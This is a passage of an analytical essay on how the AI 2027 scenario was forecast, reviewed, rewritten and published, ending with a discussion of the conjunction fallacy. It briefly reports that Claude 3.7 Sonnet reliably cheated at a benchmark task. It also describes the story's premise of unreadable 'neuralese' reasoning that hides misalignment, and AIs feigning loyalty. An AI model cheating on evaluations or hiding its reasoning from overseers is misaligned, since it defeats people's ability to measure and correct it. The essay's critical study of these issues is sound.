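| Each doubling takes 10% more time (r = 1.1) | 10% | 168 months | 10% | 71 months |

The choice of r matters a great deal. When r is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into d/(1 − r), or 45 months, and any horizon is reached by December 2028. If Lifland had required a horizon of 1,200 years instead of ten, the wait would have been about four months longer in the first row and 31 months longer in the second.

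Lifland's main argument that doublings would speed up is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do a hundred-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five may mean learning many separate things. He also told AXRP that an AI better than every human at every task should have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. But Lifland and Jurkovic conceded in a footnote that METR's definition is based on how often AIs succeed, so an AI that fails more on longer tasks will always have a finite horizon, even if humans do worse. Lifland split his odds almost evenly because he saw little evidence either way and many people disagreed with him. He remembers picking the 10 per cent figure because it seemed roughly reasonable.

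Lifland and Jurkovic then made two small adjustments, adding about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracting 1.2 months because companies have better models than they release. This puts Lifland's fastest row in July 2028. His published median from this model was August 2027, almost a year earlier. The most likely reason is that the full simulation also includes AIs speeding up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives, an effect the team later found it had overestimated.

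### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put much more weight on the second model. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of realistic AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. They estimated that the best human would score about 1.5 with eight hours per task. Claude scored about 0.6. The S-shaped curve they fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

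An AI with this score would still be some way from replacing a company's engineers, because the tasks are short, the programs are small, and the AI can check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. The milestones get strictly harder, so the AI has to cross the gaps one after another.

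| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Juggling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own kind of work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
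| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though the median of a sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians when the estimates have long upper tails. The calendar time is shorter because AIs speed up the research as they improve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. The simulation gradually approaches the full speedup as the AI crosses the gaps.

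Some of the estimates combine several guesses. To estimate how much more progress AIs would need to work without ready-made tests, Lifland first guessed that they would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if they could no longer try a task many times and keep the best-scoring attempt. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is vaguer still. Then he took 10 to 50 per cent of the result, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have learned much of this already. He gave the ranges to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, which combined them into roughly 0.8 to 45 months. He thought this was about right and used it.

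This isn't dishonest, since he wrote down every step. But the final date combines many judgements, and someone with different judgements can put them into the same model and get a very different date, as FutureSearch did.

### FutureSearch's longer wait

| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
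| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each entry gives a forecaster's median and 80 per cent interval, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival before the interval and a 10 per cent chance after it. The last row adds the forecasters' judgement about factors the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy. Three FutureSearch forecasters gave the dates, but only two of them estimated the gaps.

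FutureSearch disagreed with Lifland mostly about what happens after AIs can do long tasks. Its forecasters expected AIs to manage month-long tasks sooner than he predicted, but they thought learning to work without constant feedback would take three times as long as he estimated. They noted that AI agents taking RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it 3.4 times. The forecasters expected AIs to rely less on this checking by the time they had crossed the earlier gaps. An AI in a real company would also have to deal with dozens of people whose preferences are unclear and keep changing.

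On the day AI 2027 came out, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explained FutureSearch's view in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. They argued that real-world experiments take weeks or months, which limits how much AIs can speed up research. They doubted that many leading companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, because OpenAI talked more about consumer revenue. They also thought a slower timeline would give the American government more chances to step in.

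The difference in dates must come mainly from the gaps, because the government argument can't explain most of it. FutureSearch's median was already 2032 in a model that assumes no government slowdown. When the forecasters took everything into account, that median moved by only one year and Lifland's moved by two.

FutureSearch also forecast a longer first stage of the takeoff, with a median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, against 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Projects rarely commission forecasts that contradict their own story and publish them on their site. The AI 2027 team deserves credit for doing so, although few readers of the story would have seen the forecasts.

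### Did the models produce the story?

Many people assumed that the research supplements shaped the story. *When Decades Become Days*, published by Second Thoughts, says that the scenario's authors provided "a detailed model of AI timelines, the size of a small book". Scott Alexander encouraged this kind of reading in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that the supplements turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution" and that many people seemed to have missed them.

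Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the timelines model had played a much smaller role. In his view it had vaguely informed the story, like a quick calculation a blogger might do halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. He suspected that any authors who disagreed were confused about where their own beliefs came from. Another commenter reported that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the supplements hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense.

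Kokotajlo replied that it was false to say they hadn't. He called Habryka's description somewhat accurate, but thought it undersold the research. After talking to Lifland to work out what had happened, he explained that the team had written the story and the supplements in parallel, going back and forth for months to edit both, and that their views had changed along the way.

By this account, the team put Dean's computing figures straight into the story and chose the AIs' goals because of early versions of the goals supplement. The security research changed little in the story but made the team more confident about the theft. For takeoff, the practice scenario used a simplified version of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The team's own later work determined which milestones the story focused on and how much each sped up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland could not remember whether it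 also changed the pace of the story. The story took its date from Kokotajlo's median forecast at the start of the project, and the published timelines model served mostly as a sanity check.

Lifland gave a similar account to AXRP in August 2026. He said the team copied the compute forecasts, which were finished early, into the scenario. He said they started the goals supplement because nobody knew what goals to give the AI, then wrote out hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. But he described the timelines and takeoff models as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. This is a weaker claim than Kokotajlo's, because a sanity check, unlike an explanation, can show that the reasoning is wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Kokotajlo compared memories with Lifland before writing his answer.

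The supplements support part of this history. The time-horizon model starts from a measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two months after the December 2024 draft, so the model can't have produced the draft's dates. The takeoff model doesn't quite match the story. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, the model's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but in the race ending superintelligence arrives in December 2027. One possible reason is that the model assumes no growth in the computing power used for training, which grows a lot in the story.

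The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's thinking in 2024. Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had not yet done much training on such tasks, and a few more tenfold increases might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark that looked likely to remain unbeaten past 2027. He had combined these arguments with what he called a very crude, handwavy version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Habryka's comparison with a quick sum seems fair for this early version. The published model is far more elaborate, but it was produced after the date had been chosen.

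### From 2027 to 2028

The later research changed the authors' minds. Together with some new evidence, it moved Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028. A year before publication, Lifland had expected broadly superhuman AI in the mid-2030s, but after the timelines work and METR's results, his median was earlier, around 2031. The gap between the two forecasts shrank from perhaps eight years to about three, which would be surprising if the models had only served to justify what each author already thought.

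The story stayed with 2027, the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast, partly to spare the team a lot of rewriting. He also thought moving everything back by about a year wouldn't have changed the implications much.

The claim about implications is debatable, because setting the story a year later would put the committee's vote in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. A president deciding then whether to slow down the country's leading AI company, just after a whistleblower's leak, might well act differently. The choice is still easy to understand, since the team had a nearly finished story and 2027 remained one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder in the models.

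The authors disclosed the difference from the beginning. In the story's first footnote, AI Futures Project wrote that the team's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that broadly matches humans) was somewhat later, and that the scenario depicted "something like our mode." Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo mentioned the change in a short forum post, on Twitter and in an interview with Kevin Roose of the New York Times. He later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. The team added the front-page note in November 2025, seven months after publication.

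The team disclosed its median, but most people don't read footnotes, and the title has 2027 in it. The team's *Research* page also introduced the timelines supplement with "AI 2027 predicts AIs with superhuman coding ability in 2027," although the all-things-considered medians in that supplement were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Putting the November note on the front page at launch would have taken very little effort.

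### Whether later research can still support the story

Suppose an engineer sketches a bridge from experience and then calculates whether it will stand. Although the calculation did not produce the sketch, it is still good evidence that the bridge is safe, as long as it could have given a bad result and the engineer would have changed the sketch if it had.

Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. That was unlikely, because Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps interval runs from 2025 to after 2050, and a forecast that wide rules out very little. When the research did move Kokotajlo's median to a less convenient date, the team left the story unchanged. The people choosing the model's inputs also knew which date would support the story. In a later model, Lifland guarded against a related problem by estimating how hard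 each increase in time horizon would be before he saw what his estimates implied for the horizon's growth rate.

FutureSearch's forecast is the better test because its forecasters had no story to defend. They used the same benchmarks-and-gaps framework and got a median four years later than Lifland's. Their all-things-considered interval begins in 2027, so they gave the superhuman coder roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving by then. The supplement therefore supports treating a date like the story's as a real possibility, as Alexander told people to do, but not as a best guess.

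AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's earlier timelines and takeoff models and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. This weakened the research support for the story, but the plot stayed the same. Anyone who believed the date published in April 2025 because of that month's model should have switched to a later date in December.

The other supplements have a different limitation, because they take much of the story as their starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 because that is when the story has one. Kokotajlo took his description of Agent-3's training from the scenario, and Dean based his security projections on the race branch. These supplements can support claims about what is likely to follow if an event happens, but they give no evidence that the first event will happen. The five supplements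 are not five independent reasons to believe AI 2027, because they share some of the same assumptions.

The compute supplement has the strongest claim to support the story, at least in its first half. Dean wrote that his estimates of chip production and distribution were largely independent of the scenario. The later parts, on how the leading company would use its chips, depend much more on the story's rapid progress. The production estimates are useful even to people who reject the rest of AI 2027. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's work for its own projections of the world's computing power.

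## Comments from outside readers before publication

FutureSearch's forecasters published their disagreement with the team. Most of the other outsiders who read AI 2027 before its release commented in Google Docs that the team has not published. Nearly everything known about this stage comes from later statements by the authors and one contractor who worked on the website.

### How the comments came in

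Some time after mid-October 2024, AI Futures Project posted a notice on its website inviting anyone who wanted to review a draft of the scenario to get in touch. This probably didn't bring in many more readers, since only people who had heard of the small new nonprofit would have found the notice. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team also sent out drafts several times, and that more than 100 people left comments in the biggest round, at the end of December 2024.

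He said they then spent a couple of months trying to incorporate the comments while they built the website and Alexander rewrote the text. If each of 100 people left ten comments, the team would have had 1,000 to deal with, or about 16 every working day even over the full three months before publication. They can't have discussed each one with the person who wrote it. The text the December readers saw also changed a good deal before publication, though the team shared later drafts with some people.

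Oliver Habryka, whose company Lightcone built the website, later called the requests for feedback on AI 2027 the most intense he had seen for any big writing project. He remembered dozens of people commenting, perhaps hundreds, over many dozens of revisions. In a later comment he mentioned about ten versions, possibly because each version went through several revisions. Since he could read other people's comments, at least some readers were probably working in shared documents. This lets readers argue with each other and avoid pointing out the same mistake twice, but it also makes their opinions less independent.

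The team has given different counts of outside readers. AI Futures Project reported feedback from "over 100 people" on the front page, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work, but wrote on the About page that "hundreds of people" had reviewed the text. Kokotajlo said in a forum reply that about a hundred people had commented before publication. The simplest explanation is that the team sent the text to hundreds of people and about a hundred responded. Another is that the smaller figures cover only the December round and the larger one covers all the rounds. No one on the team has explained the difference.

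### Who the readers were

Seventy-nine people agreed to be thanked by name. That list includes most of the commenters if about 100 people commented, but at most two in five if the total was 200 or more.

AI Futures Project listed the names without affiliations. Some of the better-known people are easy to identify, and the table gives their positions around the time of publication.

| Group | Some of the named reviewers |
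|---|---|
| AI companies | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Holden Karnofsky (Anthropic) |
| People who left OpenAI in late 2024 | Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Richard Ngo |
| AI safety organisations | Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research), Malo Bourgon (MIRI) |
| Funders of AI safety work | Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith (Open Philanthropy) |
| Policy | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Tim Fist (Institute for Progress), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation) |
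| Universities | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Anton Korinek (Virginia), Gary Marcus (emeritus at New York University) |
| Forecasters and bloggers | Nuño Sempere, Tolga Bilge, Zvi Mowshowitz |

These readers know a great deal about AI, and several could have caught mistakes that the authors would have missed. Korinek is an economist who studies the effects of AI on work and growth. Toner has studied AI policy in China, which none of the authors' biographies mentions. But a large share of the well-known readers had worried about advanced AI for years, or work for organizations that exist because of that worry. Shlegeris is the researcher whose request for a year-by-year account Kokotajlo had quoted in 2021.

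The clearest exception is Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that chatbots like ChatGPT are much further from human-level intelligence than their makers claim. When defending the review process, Kokotajlo has said that Marcus read a draft and liked it. According to a correction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team sent Marcus the full draft and all the background research, but he read only bits of it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog summarized Marcus's public view of AI 2027 as "it is narrative masquerading as forecasting." These accounts can all be true, because a person can enjoy part of a draft, think it worth publishing, and still reject it as a forecast.

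We can infer little from the name of the best-known sceptic on the list, and even less from the others. Nobody outside the team can tell whether a given person read everything or one chapter, or whether they thought 2027 was plausible. The list is also incomplete. Kokotajlo said that Dean Ball, a policy writer who is much friendlier to fast AI progress, read a draft and liked it, but Ball isn't listed. Ball already had a connection to the team, having published an article with Kokotajlo in *Time* in October 2024. Other readers may have stayed anonymous because they disagreed with the scenario, their employers wouldn't have liked it, or they never answered the team's email.

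At least two people on the list had also worked on the forecasts. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines supplement, and Bilge was one of FutureSearch's forecasters. This is normal for a thank-you list, but a journal would disqualify them as referees.

### Comments, endorsements and peer review

None of the outside readers of AI 2027 could stop the team from publishing it. At a journal, an editor picks a few experts, usually without telling the author who they are, and can refuse to publish if the author doesn't answer their objections well enough. People have used "reviewed" for several kinds of outside reading, which give readers very different reasons to trust a text.

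| | Who chooses the reviewer? | Must the author answer? | Is the exchange public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | The author, or the readers themselves by volunteering | No | Usually not |
| Endorsement | The author, who also decides whether to print it | No | Only the praise |
| Independent forecast | The author, if it is commissioned | No | Yes, if the author publishes it |
| Refereed peer review | A journal editor | Yes | Usually not, though some journals publish the reports |

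Going by this table, peer review is no more open than a Google Doc. Its advantage is that the author doesn't choose the reviewers or decide whether the work is published. An independent forecast instead lets readers see how far it differs from the author's own. FutureSearch's later dates are useful for this reason, even though the team recruited the forecasters itself.

In an endorsement displayed prominently on the front page, Bengio highly recommended reading the scenario, saying that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that this kind of writing could help people notice important questions. He didn't say he expected superhuman AI in 2027 or found either ending likely. In *Footnotes*, the website's page of notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland introduce him as a professor in Montreal, the founder of the Mila research institute, and the world's most-cited computer scientist. They don't say which parts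 he read. His recommendation is good evidence that a leading researcher thought AI 2027 worth reading, but it isn't a reason to change an estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive.

### What the comments changed

The team has published no earlier drafts, no list of changes, and no reader's comment together with the team's reply. Kokotajlo has told several stories about what the team learned while writing, but in each the lesson came from the war games or the writing itself rather than from a reader's objection.

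AI Futures Project gives special thanks to Lisa Thiergart and David Abecassis for early ideas and feedback, but doesn't say what the ideas were. Abecassis's alternate branch is the only disagreement from an outside reader that the public can read at length. Because it is a separate story, it doesn't reveal what he persuaded the authors to change in AI 2027.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the hundred or so commenters included people in Washington whom the team asked about politics. They didn't know the answers either, so their advice is hard to find in the plot. The only political change he described was that the team dropped the passage of SB 1047 because the bill failed.

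Lifland explained on LessWrong that the team had asked a few people, most notably some FutureSearch forecasters, to review the timelines forecast, and then added FutureSearch as an author. He mainly wanted the forecasters' numbers and didn't ask for their opinions of the model's design, though they formed some.

The comments may still have improved the text a great deal. A hundred knowledgeable people could easily have supplied several hundred small corrections, such as to a date, a chip count or an official's job title, and readers can't detect these in the final version. If the team published the December draft, anyone could compare the two and see roughly how much changed.

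### Whether a journal should have refereed it

A reader who generally supported the AI Futures Project complained on its blog that ordinary people have no good way to tell which claims about AI risk to believe. He noted that no journal had reviewed AI 2027 and that experts disagreed about whether this mattered. By his summary, the economist Tyler Cowen thought the team should have submitted it to one, while Mowshowitz, who was one of the named reviewers, replied that "this IS the peer review", meaning the public argument about the scenario.

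Kokotajlo answered that his first priority was to get the ideas right and his second was to explain them clearly to a wide audience. He wrote that prestige wasn't his comparative advantage, and that plenty of prestigious researchers, such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, already said the risks were real. This answers only the half of the complaint that concerns prestige. Journal referees are also supposed to find errors, which should help with his first priority.

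A better defence is that journal review would have been slow. The story opens in mid-2025, a few months after it was published, and many journals would have taken longer than that to reach a decision. It is also hard to name a journal with referees for a story about spies, chips, presidents and the goals of AI systems. Both defences are weaker for the supplements. Journals already publish work close to a forecast of chip production or a simulation of AI progress, and the team could have submitted the supplements separately while releasing the story on time.

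The supplements also needed outside review more than the story did. Lifland wrote that the team shared the timelines forecast with everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. He estimated that the team spent about 5 per cent as much effort on the forecast as on the scenario. Nobody raised the faults that critics found after publication. So the comments from "over 100 people" are a reason to trust the story more than a typical blog post, but hardly any reason to trust the timelines model, even though it is on the same website.

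### Comparisons with other reports

A climate researcher argued on LessWrong that the team should have sought more outside review because it was aiming for so much publicity. The researcher wrote that frightening scenarios can harm people's mental health, and that groups publishing climate disaster scenarios generally get much more outside review first. The researcher suggested that experts, including critics of short timelines, should have to vouch for the rigour of such work before its release, or at least publish their own commentaries alongside it.

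Kokotajlo doubted that approval from sceptics would reassure anyone, because it would make AI 2027 harder to dismiss. He did not claim that the scenario had been reviewed more than climate scenarios, which he didn't know well, but he thought it was "head and shoulders" above every other AI scenario in rigour and quality. He is probably right that no other dated AI scenario had gone through comparable review. This is a low bar, since most such scenarios are blog posts by one or two people, as his own was in 2021.

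AI 2027 is harder to compare with long AI forecasts that don't tell a story. In the LessWrong argument where Habryka praised how many people had read the drafts, his opponent suspected that "bio anchors" had done better at getting good feedback. "Bio anchors" is Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated when AI would transform the world by comparing the computing power it needs with that of brains and evolution. The opponent gave no details, said the point wasn't central, and was happy to take Habryka's word that AI 2027 had been through a lot of review, so they never settled the question.

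Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe is easier to compare because its reviews are public. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked for reviews of his draft. He posted twelve, two of them anonymous, with replies to some points and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to let him publish the review. Later, 21 people with outstanding forecasting records also reviewed the report. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda all wrote public reviews of it, so two of AI 2027's authors were already familiar with this kind of public review.

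These reviewers weren't a neutral sample either. One reader was surprised that so few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers, and Carlsmith agreed that he would like more. But readers knew who had reviewed the report and could read what they thought. A dozen signed reviews may well improve a draft less than marginal notes from a hundred people, but they are more useful to an outsider deciding how much to believe.

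### A like-minded circle

Some critics think the scenario's problems start with its authors' assumptions. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a commenter defended Kokotajlo by noting that he had left OpenAI over safety. The critic replied that leaving shows he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, but he could still have taken most of his starting assumptions from it. The critic was discussing the authors, but the argument also applies to the four reviewers who had recently left OpenAI.

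People in this circle disagree with each other, often sharply. MIRI's staff think a good outcome is much less likely than the authors do, and others on the list expect AI to progress more slowly. Such readers are well placed to notice a security measure that wouldn't work or a company acting in a way it wouldn't in reality. They are less likely to object to the idea that AIs could speed up AI research many times over, because most of them already take it seriously. An open invitation still draws mostly people who find the premise interesting, since someone who thinks it is nonsense has little reason to spend time correcting the scenario's details.

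The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that wrote its own AI scenarios, organised its feedback more formally. It brought together outside experts on advanced AI and consulted them in structured sessions, supplemented by informal conversations. Such sessions let the organisers put the same question to everyone, including people who would have stopped reading a draft early, but the organisers still choose who attends.

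Kokotajlo told the climate researcher that publishing sceptics' critiques next to a scenario was a good idea, and that the team might do some version of it in future. They did so with *AI 2040*. The team paid a consultant to criticise the drafts, then asked for a public post on the remaining disagreements to accompany the launch. They didn't review the post beforehand. In it, the consultant warned readers about the payment, wrote that the team had addressed some of the earlier criticisms but not others, and accused the team of accepting a sharp takeoff too uncritically. The team rejected a suggestion to remove every date after the deal between the United States and China, and used one of those dates in the title.

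## Rewriting by a professional writer, and the website

In early 2025, while the team worked through the readers' comments, Scott Alexander rewrote the text and Lightcone Infrastructure built the website. Their work made AI 2027 much easier to read and somewhat easier to check. It also made the scenario more convincing, which is awkward for a forecast, because adding a vivid detail can make a story seem more likely even though it lowers the chance that the whole story comes true.

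### What Alexander did

AI Futures Project joked on its About page that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours", referring to Alexander. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined credit even for "the lion's share of the writing and publicity". Lifland told AXRP that Alexander, despite working part-time, was "probably a very large contributor to the success", because he rewrote a few drafts, including the last, and made each one much more engaging.

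Alexander may be understating his role, or his account could be literally true. The team wrote the drafts he worked from and five long supplements, so even if he rewrote the whole story, he could have done less than half of the writing. His publicity work included appearing with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He compared himself to a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert, and hoped his fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo.

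Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that Alexander rewrote the scenario several times after the team had written it, and that the events remained the team's best guess. The team was still revising the story during those rewrites, though. A writer who asks why a character does something may also prompt the team to invent a reason. But nobody has said that Alexander changed the plot, and he says he was trying to absorb the team's worldview well enough to do it justice.

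The rewriting probably kept many readers who would have given up on a technical report. A partner at a European venture fund later told the team on the AI Futures Project's blog that well-educated friends immediately gave up on the team's newer research because of the acronyms. She thought the fiction-like writing had helped AI 2027 spread.

### Forecast and tone in the published text

Since the team hasn't published an earlier draft, outsiders can't tell which sentences are Alexander's. The boxes of technical explanation seem to have been rewritten less than the story. In one, an author compares how an AI represents a sandwich with "the circuitry in my brain", although the rest of the site uses "we".

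In some chapters the forecast is easy to separate from the tone. In the mid-2025 chapter, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, and people on Twitter share stories about tasks the agents have bungled hilariously. Without these comic details, AI 2027 would still predict that agents would be unreliable and struggle to find widespread use, that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month, and that many companies would use them anyway.

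The chapter for June 2027 is harder to divide up:

| What happens in the story | The forecast in it | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Most of OpenBrain's staff can't usefully contribute any more | AIs do most of the research | Some people don't realise this and get in the way |
| Researchers go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress | Research is many times faster than normal | The feeling of falling behind overnight |
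| They burn themselves out in the last few months in which their labour matters | AIs will soon overtake the best human researchers | Exhaustion, and a sense of an ending |

Readers can check the sentence about going to bed against a box in the same chapter, where AI Futures Project wrote that OpenBrain was improving its algorithms at ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a week's progress (168 hours) takes about 17 hours. This is longer than a night's sleep, but about right for someone who leaves work at six in the evening and returns at eleven the next morning.

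According to the same box, research would slow by 50 per cent if OpenBrain removed its human researchers completely, so people in their last few months of usefulness are still doubling the company's speed. The story does mention that the best human researchers are still adding value, but someone who skips the box will mostly remember tired people watching the AIs work. An editor who wanted a neutral version of this chapter would have to decide which of these facts to emphasise, and that decision would affect how close to full automation the company seems.

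### What the website does for a reader who wants to check

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the site. According to a Lightcone fundraising post, the AI 2027 team paid about $100,000, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work. Lightcone claimed around 30 per cent of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the AI 2027 team's estimate was closer to 15 per cent. If credit means the share of the impact that would have been missing without Lightcone, the website increased the impact by 43 per cent on Lightcone's figure and 18 per cent on the team's. Both figures are guesses by people with an interest in the answer, and Lightcone was asking for donations when it published them.

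The side panel and the charts in the text replace vague words like "better" and "faster" with figures that can prove wrong. For 2026, AI Futures Project gave OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue, $40 billion in computing costs and a power requirement of 6 gigawatts, and put the world's AI power use at 38 gigawatts. Anyone can compare these with real figures once the year is over. The chart has no ranges, though, so readers can't tell whether revenue of $20 billion or $60 billion would have surprised the team.

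Much of the reasoning is in boxes that readers click to open. One box covers "neuralese", the long lists of numbers that Agent-3 passes back to itself as it thinks, which people can't read as they can read the written reasoning of today's AIs. AI Futures Project explained there that a written token holds about 17 bits of information and that neuralese could carry over 1,000 times more. It reproduced a figure from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta, said that to its knowledge no leading company had used the method in its best models, and guessed why. It also conceded that AIs might still be reasoning mostly in honest English when they automate research, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic."

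Sceptical readers need this information, but it is in a box that many readers will never open. The design lets people follow the plot without interruption, but it also lets them miss the team's doubts about an assumption the plot depends on. The numbered notes, where the team disclosed its later median, involve the same trade-off. The short chapter on mid-2025 alone has five. The charts include the website's address, so someone who sees a copied chart can find the source, though the copy won't include the boxes and notes.

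The two endings show readers which decision the authors thought mattered most. They also make the forecast look more open than it is. The endings differ greatly on whether humanity survives, but only slightly on when superintelligence arrives, which is December 2027 in the race ending and by April 2028 in the slowdown ending.

A professional-looking site can also suggest more agreement than there was. Lightcone did an excellent job on the design, and visitors could not have guessed from it that Lightcone partly disbelieved the forecast. Lightcone thinks AI 2027 probably helped the world, but considers the timelines too short and the slowdown ending "hilariously over-optimistic" about making AI safe. It also described some of the forecasting work as "confused semi-formal models" that had become too complicated for the authors to understand.

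The team wrote on its blog that the format "worked way better than we expected" and that it would probably keep using it. It was less keen on making a film or video game, which would have required sacrifices in the content.

### Why detail can mislead

In August 2027 of the story, the president worries that the AIs may only be pretending to be loyal. AI Futures Project wrote that he worries because, like all politicians, he is used to people who flatter him and later betray him. This reason makes his worry easier to believe, but it also makes the story less likely to come true, because a president could have the same worry for other reasons.

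For two events A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the president worries and, if he does, a 25 per cent chance that past betrayals are the reason. The chance that he worries because of past betrayals is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. Adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable, because the probability of the detail, given the rest of the scenario, can't be more than 1.

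People often judge as if adding a detail to an event could make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. They asked students to rank a list of possible findings by probability. For half the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23 per cent ranked the killing as more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with 50 per cent of the group given the motive.

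Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with professional forecasters is closer to AI 2027. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations would happen that year. Everyone chose from nine values, ranging from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about a fall in oil consumption, and had earlier asked 245 Canadian students a similar question about a flood.

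| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

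These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters rated the invasion and the break together as more than three times as likely as the break, although the break happens in every future where both events do.

There is an innocent explanation for this. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a break that the others hadn't considered. If so, the 0.14 per cent estimate was too low, and the extra detail made the forecasts more accurate.

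But people also make the error when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The more detailed answer was chosen by 58 per cent. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, only 29 per cent made the mistake. This suggests that many of the errors came from the link between age and heart attacks, and a good story has many such links.

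Psychologists have argued about how much of this is bad reasoning. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a single, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Some researchers think people reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", as in everyday speech, and so give a sensible answer to a different question.

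This can't be the whole explanation, because the error also appears in choices between bets, where nobody has to interpret the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and asked 59 people which sequence they would bet on, RGRRR or RGRRRG. The second is the first with an extra green at the end, so it can't come up unless the first does too, but 63 per cent still chose it. People do much better when they estimate how many people in a group fit each description, which makes it easier to see that one group is inside the other.

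Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way to judge probabilities. One of their reasons, which applies directly to AI 2027, is that people tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. AI 2027 describes a chain of steps leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027. A delay could come from a chip shortage, a financial crash, a new law or a research idea that doesn't work. None of these makes an especially good story, but together they may be more likely than the chain.

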